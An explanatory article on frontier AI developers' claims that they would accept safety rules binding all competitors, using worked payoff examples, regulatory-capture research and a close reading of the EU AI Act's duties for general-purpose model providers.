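# Frontier AI developers and rules that bind every company in a market

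## What do AI companies mean by rules that bind everyone?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. There are few of them because one such model costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put their number in the United States at five to ten. Governments have begun to write rules for these companies. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other firms build into their products. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones.

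The companies have welcomed some of these rules and fought others. When they object, they often cite competition. Safeguards take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind companies that do not. A company making what can be called the universality argument opposes a rule because it would not bind competitors, and says it would accept the same rule if it did. If the company really would accept it, a legislator can win its support by extending the rule to its competitors, without weakening it. But companies use "everyone" to mean quite different groups of competitors.

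The argument concerns binding law, which applies to a company whether or not it agrees and which a government can enforce with penalties. Much of what frontier developers do about severe risks rests on voluntary codes instead. In September 2023, several of them began to publish policies on how they would test and protect their models. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve that had. A company can rewrite its policy when its circumstances change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the industry's preference for light commitments to companies wanting to make their own decisions, which doesn't necessarily mean they want to do less. Voluntary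 codes can also work together with law. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary but helps companies meet legal duties.

### Why a company might refuse to go first

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The argument, in the version that took effect on 8 July, starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others kept training and releasing models with weak protections, the careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had carried on.

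In this form, the argument applies even to a company that cares only about safety and not about profit. Such a company could still decline to act alone, because acting alone would not produce safety. Lawfare quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors, who call such a situation a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

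Anthropic changed its own commitments because of this reasoning. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out that list would probably be through outside bodies with authority over all relevant frontier developers, with countries harmonizing their standards.

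Anthropic limits the claim in two ways. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer drops out of the lead and careless ones take over, has not yet arisen. In the post announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It sees the difficulty in later, more expensive measures, and gives the example of security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. The research organization RAND considers such security impossible at present and likely to need help from national security agencies. That obstacle is separate from competition, because binding every rival to the same rule would not give a company that help.

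Competition does affect the cost of security, however. How well a company must guard its models depends on who might steal them. Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers in a credible shared regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. A rule that bound them all would therefore lower the cost of security as well as spread it among them.

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic turns this reasoning into conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong case, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. If a single competitor introduces a better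 safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay. If a close rival is careless, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider doing so.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption would protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether it may release a model, Google can also consider the safeguards on other publicly available models. If equally capable models have few safeguards, it treats the added risk from its own release as probably low. The passage on broad adoption concerns industry practice, however, and Google does not ask for a law there.

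OpenAI has asked for a law, on somewhat different grounds. In June 2026, it argued that democratic governments and "not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He cited the speed of AI progress and the need for democratic control over decisions that laboratories now largely make for themselves. He added that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. A company can therefore ask for a rule that covers all its competitors without claiming that their freedom holds it back.

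### Who counts as everyone

A "universal" rule can bind every seller in one market, every developer in one country, or every developer in the world. These scopes would affect three rival companies in San Francisco, Paris and Hangzhou differently. A rule for every seller in the European market binds all three once they offer a model to European customers, but does not cover what they sell only elsewhere. A rule for every developer in the United States binds the San Francisco company wherever it sells, but the other two could still sell to Americans without following it. Only a worldwide rule binds all three everywhere, and it would need an agreement between governments. A national legislature can regulate sellers, developers or both, so a "national rule" may or may not cover foreign competitors.

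A single company's statements can cover all of these scopes. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the advance of AI capabilities in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators a permanent place in its offices and access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. The democratic countries form a separate scope, wider than one country and narrower than the world, which would include the Paris company but not the one in Hangzhou.

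Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei specified a narrower group. He wrote that the most effective method was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also reach unwilling companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, quotes this sentence to attack it, and argues that such rules would shelter large incumbents from newcomers who cannot afford to comply.

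Anthropic sets the widest condition for a full halt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and little else (also quoted by Lawfare). The concern is usually about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown on one side would give the other side the lead. Staff of the AI companies set a similar condition in a July 2026 letter, which, according to Fortune (2026), calls for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company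 to the same rules at the same time.

Anthropic appears to want broader participation for more burdensome measures. It will admit evaluators unilaterally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for legislation to require testing and let the government block dangerous models, writing mainly about the United States. For a pause, Anthropic wants other countries to take part as well. OpenAI also looks beyond national rules. Lehane asks Congress for those now but says that standards "must ultimately also extend beyond national borders".

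Within any of these territories, a frontier rule covers only companies above a certain threshold. Legislators often base it on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, counted over the whole of a model's training rather than per second. Such thresholds let a law cover the largest developers and exempt a university group or a start-up. Lehane wants federal requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" but not for anyone working far from the frontier. A universal rule in this sense can exclude most of the companies that sell AI, and a developer just above the threshold may have competitors just below it.

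A local rule, made by one state within a larger market, can still be origin-neutral, meaning that it applies to any company that does business there. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it applies to a foreign developer that deploys such a model there just as it does to a local one. By contrast, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found no specific language in California's act on a developer's activity within the state. When a company objects that a state law is "only local", it may mean that some rival escapes the law, or merely that other states have different laws.

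### An unbound rival or a tangle of rules

Competitive disadvantage and patchwork cost are separate objections. The first is that a rule burdens one company and spares its rival. The second is that a company must follow many different rules at once, with separate definitions, reports and deadlines.

A patchwork of laws and a competitive disadvantage can each occur without the other. If fifty American states passed fifty different laws, and each applied to everyone who sells there, companies that sell across the country would all face the same patchwork, although large ones could more easily pay for lawyers. If Congress instead passed one clear law for developers based in the United States, that law would not create a patchwork, but an American company could fairly say that a competitor in Hangzhou was not bound by it. Uniform rules end a patchwork however strict they are, even if they require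 nothing. A competitive disadvantage ends when the law also binds the rival, or when it stops binding the company that complained.

In practice, the complaints are made together. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban, but according to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he wrote in a newspaper article that it aimed to prevent inconsistent state laws that might burden companies or weaken America's position against China, and that he was "sympathetic to these concerns". A ban would have dealt with the inconsistency. It would not have imposed any rules on Chinese developers, so it could have helped against China only by sparing American companies the burden of state rules.

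When federal law displaces state law, the legal term is preemption. Under floor preemption, federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones standing, so requirements can still vary by state. A federal ceiling would also remove the stricter state laws, which gives companies one standard to meet but prevents any state from requiring more. Amodei outlined principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes his view that the law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Lehane proposes reaching uniformity through what he calls reverse federalism, in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later writes the result into national law. He does not want harmonization to freeze the requirements.

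### The developers

The companies differ in where they are based and how they release their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an app or online service. Many companies do both, so the table gives each company's main practice.

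| Developer | Home country | Best-known models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Mainly withholds; has published some smaller models |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Withholds |
| Google | United States | Gemini, Gemma | Withholds Gemini; publishes the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Mixed: published Llama; withholds some newer models |
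| Microsoft | United States | MAI, Phi | Mixed: publishes the small Phi models |
| Amazon | United States | Nova | Mainly withholds |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Mainly withholds; has published older versions |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Mainly publishes; withholds some commercial models |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | China | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | Mainly publish |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Publishes many models; withholds some of the largest |

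METR's list of twelve companies with published safety policies includes all seven American companies in the table, but not Mistral or the Chinese developers.

The difference in release matters to any rule meant to treat competitors alike. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. One that has published the weights has lost most of that control, and would find it close to impossible to meet a duty to monitor users that would be routine for the first developer. Published weights also cross borders easily, so a business in Chicago can download a model from Hangzhou and run it without the developer having sold anything in the United States. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, so frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

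## How can a company's appeal to universal rules be tested?

The universality argument is also a prediction about how a company will respond to rules that cover its rivals too. Legislators sometimes write such rules, so observers can check the prediction. But the response can be hard to interpret, because a company can have several reasons to want or not want a rule that covers everyone, and different reasons can lead it to issue the same press release. An example with invented numbers helps to separate these reasons.

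### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, sell in the same market and each earns 10. Either can adopt a safeguard, such as a month of extra testing before each release, at a cost of 2. The safeguard makes a serious accident less likely. Since an accident would damage the whole industry, each company gains 1.5 for every company that adopts the safeguard, including itself. But if only one company adopts it, that company loses 3 in sales to its rival because impatient customers switch.

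If only A adopts, it pays 2, gets a benefit of 1.5 and loses 3 in sales to B, so it earns 10 − 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 6.5. B pays nothing, gets the same benefit and gains the sales A lost, so it earns 10 + 1.5 + 3 = 14.5. If both adopt, each pays 2 and gets the benefit twice, and customers have no reason to switch, so each earns 10 − 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 11.

| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not adopt** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 14.5, B earns 6.5 |
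| **A adopts** | A earns 6.5, B earns 14.5 | A earns 11, B earns 11 |

A earns more without the safeguard whatever B does: 10 rather than 6.5 if B doesn't adopt it, and 14.5 rather than 11 if B does. B faces the same choice, so neither adopts it and each earns 10, although each would earn 11 if both adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to adopt together would not be enough, because either company could earn 14.5 by breaking it while the other kept it. A law with a penalty above 3.5 would make adopting the safeguard more profitable than going without it. A company in this market can therefore refuse to adopt the safeguard alone and still be sincere in asking for a law that requires it.

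If the safeguard instead costs 4 and both companies adopt it, each earns 9, less than the 10 it earns with no rule, so each opposes the universal rule as well as a local one. Neither can afford to act alone, since a lone adopter would earn only 4.5. A company with a cost of 2 and a company with a cost of 4 can therefore say the same thing about a local rule, and their answers differ only when a legislature offers a universal one. A company gains from the universal rule only if its safeguard costs less than 3, the combined benefit of two adoptions. Lost sales, however large, don't affect that decision, because a rule that binds both companies gives customers no reason to switch.

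Suppose instead that the cost is 2 again, but the market includes a third company that the rule does not bind. If the third company takes 1.5 in business from each of the two bound companies, each earns 9.5 instead of 11 and has a sincere reason to oppose the rule, even though others might describe it as universal. Extending the rule to the third company would remove that reason. But if the third company took only 0.5 from each, they would still earn 10.5 and should still want the rule. Pointing to an unbound competitor is therefore not enough to show that the rule would harm a company.

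The numbers can include more than profit, such as the value a company places on avoiding a catastrophe. Outsiders can't observe them, and the company itself may be guessing. But outsiders can watch how the company behaves when the terms of a rule change.

### When a rule costs rivals more

A company may also support a universal rule because the rule will hurt its competitors. Suppose a safeguard does nothing for safety. A already employs the testers it needs, so compliance costs it 1, while B pays 4. B raises its prices and loses 2 in sales to A. Under a rule that binds both, A earns 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 and B earns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. A earns the same 11 as it did with the useful safeguard in the first example, and it can praise the rule in the same words.

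When a company supports a rule because it would burden competitors more, economists call this raising rivals' costs. The best evidence for it comes from climate policy. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, models two firms that offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who sets the level of regulation, and then compete for customers. Regulation raises both firms' costs, but by different amounts, and a firm lobbies for it only if its cost advantage is large enough. Kennard also found that firms whose competitors faced high expected costs were significantly more likely to lobby for a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. She had to estimate those costs from location, and the correlation can't establish any one company's motive.

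Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed the state's renewable energy standard in 2004. After the standard took effect, Xcel found that it burdened competitors with older gas plants far more, and Xcel gained market share. By 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter standard. The aluminium producer Alcoa supported the 2009 carbon bill even though American buyers imported about 60 percent of their primary aluminium, and the bill's limits would not have applied to the production of much of it. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, while its domestic competitor Noranda relied on coal and threatened to move to Mexico. A company can therefore want a rule that doesn't bind its foreign rivals, if it gains enough of an advantage over its domestic ones.

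In AI, such an advantage probably comes from size. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and a testing programme whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that these costs can entrench large companies, which can more easily afford them. A company that supports a rule for this reason can be expected to oppose measures that lighten the burden on smaller competitors. In the example, if the government paid B's extra cost of 3, B would no longer need to raise its prices, A would earn only 9, and A would turn against the rule. A company that wanted the safeguard for safety reasons would have no reason to object to the payment.

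People with moral motives and people who stand to profit often support the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that banned liquor sales on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same laws because they shut down legal sellers for a day. An AI developer could have both motives, fearing what careless rivals might build and welcoming a rule that would slow them down.

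A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, a Cambridge working paper, models a polluting firm that invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict standards to take market share from a rival that hasn't. In some situations, the protection comes about only because the firm lobbies for it, and society is better off. A legislator may therefore care more about whether a company's support for a rule will last than about the reasons for it.

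### What theories of capture predict

Regulatory capture is the broader term for an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it, and it covers two different fears. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, such as by keeping out newcomers. Specialists in AI policy worry more about too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 such specialists about the United States. Their main concern was that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, as one of the channels. A company seeking protection from newcomers would welcome a strict universal rule, while one seeking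 freedom from regulation would try to weaken it, so a company's response to such a rule would help show which form of capture it was pursuing.

Researchers also disagree about how to recognize capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated companies favour. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The numerical examples support Carpenter. A earns 11 both from a rule that makes the whole industry safer and from a rule that only damages B, so a legislator can't tell from A's approval which rule is being proposed.

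Claiming that a rule is regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industry groups that make this claim to defeat regulation. A company that says a safety rule would protect its larger competitors may be right, and may also simply not want the rule.

### Heavy duties, state laws and delay

A company may oppose a universal rule because of the duties themselves, as it does when the safeguard costs 4. Such a company will tend to ask for lighter duties rather than wider coverage, and may accept a weak universal rule while fighting a strong one. Genovese and Tvinnereim (2018), in *Business preferences for the European emission trading scheme*, argue that when governments introduce climate policy gradually, companies may come to support it at first and then oppose it as it becomes stricter. They tested this with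 a survey of companies' views of the EU's carbon market. If AI companies behave similarly, their support for publishing safety reports is weak evidence of whether they would accept a regulator that can block a release.

The wish for preemption has the opposite effect, because it can lead a company to support a rule it would otherwise oppose. Each company earns 10 with no rule at all. Suppose several state laws already cost a company 3 in total, which leaves it with 7. A federal law that replaced them and cost 1 would raise its earnings to 9. The company will lobby for the federal law, although it would rather have neither, and will lose interest if Congress removes the preemption clause. American utilities that burned a lot of coal were in a similar position around 2009. They backed a federal carbon market when the alternative seemed to be a mix of state schemes and direct regulation by the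 Environmental Protection Agency, and their support depended on receiving a generous share of free permits.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework shows how hard it is to tell from a text whether a company mainly wants preemption. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the proposal provision by provision and found preemption specified far more fully than the definitions, measurement methods and auditing bodies that the safeguards would need. If Congress enacted the parts as they became ready, it could override state laws years before the federal system worked. One would expect this pattern from a company that mainly wants preemption, but also from any other author, because a lawyer can draft a preemption clause in an afternoon, while nobody yet has an agreed way to measure a loss of control over an AI system. A better indication would be whether the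 company accepts a bill that keeps state laws in force until the federal safeguards operate.

A company that wants delay can keep supporting rules in general while asking for more study, or for a different legislature to act, and never supplying the text or evidence needed to settle the matter. Tran and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information and counted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups, and the civil society groups cited every type of source at two to three times the business rate. They think this conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. But the counts are only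 consistent with a strategy of delay and don't establish one, because the business category includes many companies that train no frontier models, and companies can also present evidence in meetings.

International competition gives a company another reason to wait, since no national legislature can bind every developer in the world. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law paper, criticizes Anthropic's leaders for presenting AI as a race to manage severe risks before adversaries can exploit them, arguing that this framing encourages acceleration rather than regulation. A company's concern about foreign competition may still be real, as the example of the third company showed. A sincere company should be willing to say how much business it expects to lose to foreign rivals and which rule would prevent the loss, while a company that is stalling has reason to leave both vague.

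A company's words alone are a poor guide to any of these motives. Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics that companies and governments use to capture AI regulation. They recorded 249 instances, though they don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. A company could give any of the three sincerely. The researchers themselves often disagreed about which tactics an article showed. Two of them coded each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen identical tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

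### When a company changes its mind

A company might also come to support a rule because it now takes the danger more seriously. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs 4, new evidence might convince both companies that each adoption is worth 2.5 to each of them rather than 1.5. If both adopt, each now earns 10 − 4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 11, so each supports a universal rule that it opposed the year before, even though the duties, coverage and competition are unchanged. A company that adopted the safeguard alone would still earn only 5.5, so not doing so doesn't disprove that it changed its mind.

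A reversal by itself is weak evidence that a company has changed its view of a risk. Xcel reversed its position because the rule turned out to be profitable. Companies also change position when political power shifts. General Motors sided with the Trump administration in its court fight against California's stricter vehicle standards, then switched shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election, although the cost of building efficient cars can hardly have changed in those weeks. A real change of view should follow new evidence about the risk, extend to duties the company used to resist, and last under a government that has no interest in regulation.

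Even when a company lobbies for a universal rule, its motive can be unclear. When Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a rule across Europe. They may have wanted their rivals to bear the same cost, as the universality argument predicts of companies that have accepted a rule at home. But they had by then begun to adapt their cars, and a European rule would have given them a head start over manufacturers that had not. Either motive would have led to the same lobbying, and a legislator who wanted the European rule could use the carmakers' support without deciding between them.

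### What counts as a fair offer

A refusal should count against a company only if someone offered it what it said it wanted. An offer is a fair test if it is binding, covers the rivals the company has named, and is specific enough to endorse.

A voluntary code fails this standard because any company can leave it and get the 14.5. A bill that would be binding if passed counts as an offer, even though it may never pass.

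Which developers a law must cover depends on which competitors the company cited earlier. A national law can address an objection about competitors in other states, but an objection about Chinese developers requires a law that also binds them. The company must have named its competitors before it is offered the law, because otherwise it could always name another one afterwards.

To be specific enough, a text must state which companies it covers, what they must do, who enforces it and what happens if they don't comply. The OpenAI proposal looks complete, but Khan's reading found gaps. Its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability rest on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. It would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. A rival that endorsed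 this proposal would not know what it had agreed to. Legislators could make it a fair offer by settling those points in a bill.

Ideally, the universal rule would also impose the same duties as the local rule the company opposed, so that only the coverage changed. Legislatures rarely pass such a rule. A company may support a lighter universal rule because it requires less. It may also refuse a heavier one because of the added burden, so a refusal doesn't show that its original objection was false.

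### Grading the response

Companies seldom give a plain yes or no, so the scale below runs from opposition to active help. It applies to one text at a time.

| Level of support | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Opposes | Urges lawmakers to reject the text |
| Silent | Takes no public position on the text |
| Backs the principle | Calls for regulation of this kind without supporting the text |
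| Backs a provision | Supports a named part of the text, such as its audit requirement, but not the whole |
| Endorses the text | Asks lawmakers to pass the bill as written |
| Works to pass it | Also lobbies, testifies or spends money to get it passed |

A company that urges Congress to reject a national bill counts as opposing that bill, even if it calls for national rules in principle.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has kept a similar record of developers' positions, and some of its entries are hard to classify. On SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, it lists Anthropic as a supporter and OpenAI, Meta and xAI as having no public stance. But it also cites a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global rules instead of adding state requirements, which makes OpenAI's silence look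 less neutral. For Google, the record lists the opposition of TechNet, an industry group that represents it. A trade association represents many members who may disagree, so its position needs a separate entry from the company's own.

A company that is silent in public may also be lobbying in private. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, who reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025. Federal disclosure forms name the client and the issue but don't have to state which side the client took.

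A company may endorse a bill that it has already helped to rewrite. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, points out that AI companies have the lobbying budgets, technical knowledge and legal talent to shape draft language. This process need not be corrupt, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes of regulated industries in general, and a company's engineers may well spot a real mistake. Comparing the first published draft with the version the company endorsed shows what it gained before it agreed.

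A company can also have good reasons to oppose a universal bill. If a badly drafted safeguard costs 2 and prevents no accidents, both companies earn 8 under it, and a company can reject it and still want a useful one. The company can support this explanation by publishing an amendment that fixes the fault without narrowing the bill's coverage or weakening its duties. If its amendments mainly remove duties, it is more likely to be objecting to how strict the bill is.

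A company can also risk little by supporting a rule. If a bill has only a 5 percent chance of passing, the expected cost of endorsing it is at most 5 percent of what the company would lose if it passed, and a little good publicity could be worth more than that. The endorsement becomes more informative as the bill approaches a vote, when the company might have to comply.

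## Do the EU's rules for general-purpose AI bind every provider?

The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. It is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. One chapter sets duties for any company, wherever it is based, that supplies a general-purpose AI model to the European market. The extent of those duties depends on how powerful the model is and, for less powerful models, on how the company releases it.

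### Supplying a model in Europe

*Article 2* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or for free. Companies that give away their models' weights are therefore providers, as are those that sell access.

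A company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offering that product to Europeans, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). There is an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk never qualify.

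The Act therefore applies regardless of where a provider is based, and it aims to cover every provider in the EU market. Companies in Paris and Hangzhou that offer the same kind of model to the same European customers have the same duties, except that the Hangzhou company may also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

### How powerful a model must be

Under its guidelines, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if the developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to carry systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models that can spread widely through the products built on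 them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the Act's higher threshold. Suppose also that a company in Hangzhou trains a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The Hangzhou model is general-purpose, but the Act does not presume that it carries systemic risk. Neither model reaches New York's threshold of 10^26 operations.

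Passing the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model presents a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

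These powers matter for equal treatment because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A company that finds a more efficient training method could match a competitor's model with fewer than 10^25 operations and avoid the heavier duties unless the Commission designated its model. The Act also requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

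### What each provider must do

Providers have four main duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation that includes how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

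The two documentation duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, if the provider also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A company that publishes the weights but forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, whatever their licence.

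Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

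| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Qualifying open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
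| Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The San Francisco company sells access to its model and keeps the weights private. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the company must notify the Commission and carry out every duty in the last column. Article 54 also requires it to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it offers the model there. The representative checks that the company has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If the representative has reason to believe the company is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the Commission's AI Office why.

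The Hangzhou company publishes the weights of its smaller model under a licence that qualifies for the exemption. It must have a copyright policy and a training summary and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't need technical documentation or a representative. If it then trained a larger model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens, the training would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If it released that model in Europe under the same open licence, it would have the same duties as the San Francisco company.

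The same duties may still be harder for the Hangzhou company to meet, because it gives up most of its control over the model when it publishes the weights. It would have to learn of serious incidents from users or the press, and it could not add a safeguard to copies that people already have. A provider of open weights could therefore object to these duties, but could not claim that the Act exempts its competitors.

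### Copyright and the level playing field

The Act's clearest appeal to fair competition concerns copyright. EU law lets copyright holders exclude their works from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, which AI developers use to gather training data. If a newspaper in Madrid opted out, and the Paris company had to leave out the newspaper's articles while the San Francisco company trained on them in Virginia, the American model would have an advantage with European customers.

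Recital 106 extends the duty to have a copyright policy to any provider on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated purpose is a "level playing field" among all providers that sell in Europe, so that none can get ahead there by following laxer copyright rules than the EU's. The recital does not apply the same reasoning to safety tests or try to equalize competition in other markets.

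Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act's copyright duties reach outside the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, Article 53 seems to require providers to respect a copyright holder's opt-out wherever they train, unless they keep the model out of the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* says the wording about foreign training applies to the copyright policy, not to the separate duty to publish a training summary. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes an "extraterritorial gap" between the Act and copyright law.

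Copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying done in Virginia. The binding text in Article 53 requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and a provider could argue that Union law does not cover copying outside the Union. The Commission could answer that the Act only sets a condition for selling the resulting model in Europe, and doesn't make the copying in Virginia illegal. The recital supports the Commission's reading, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. If a court accepted the provider's argument, the San Francisco company would keep the advantage that the recital was meant to remove.

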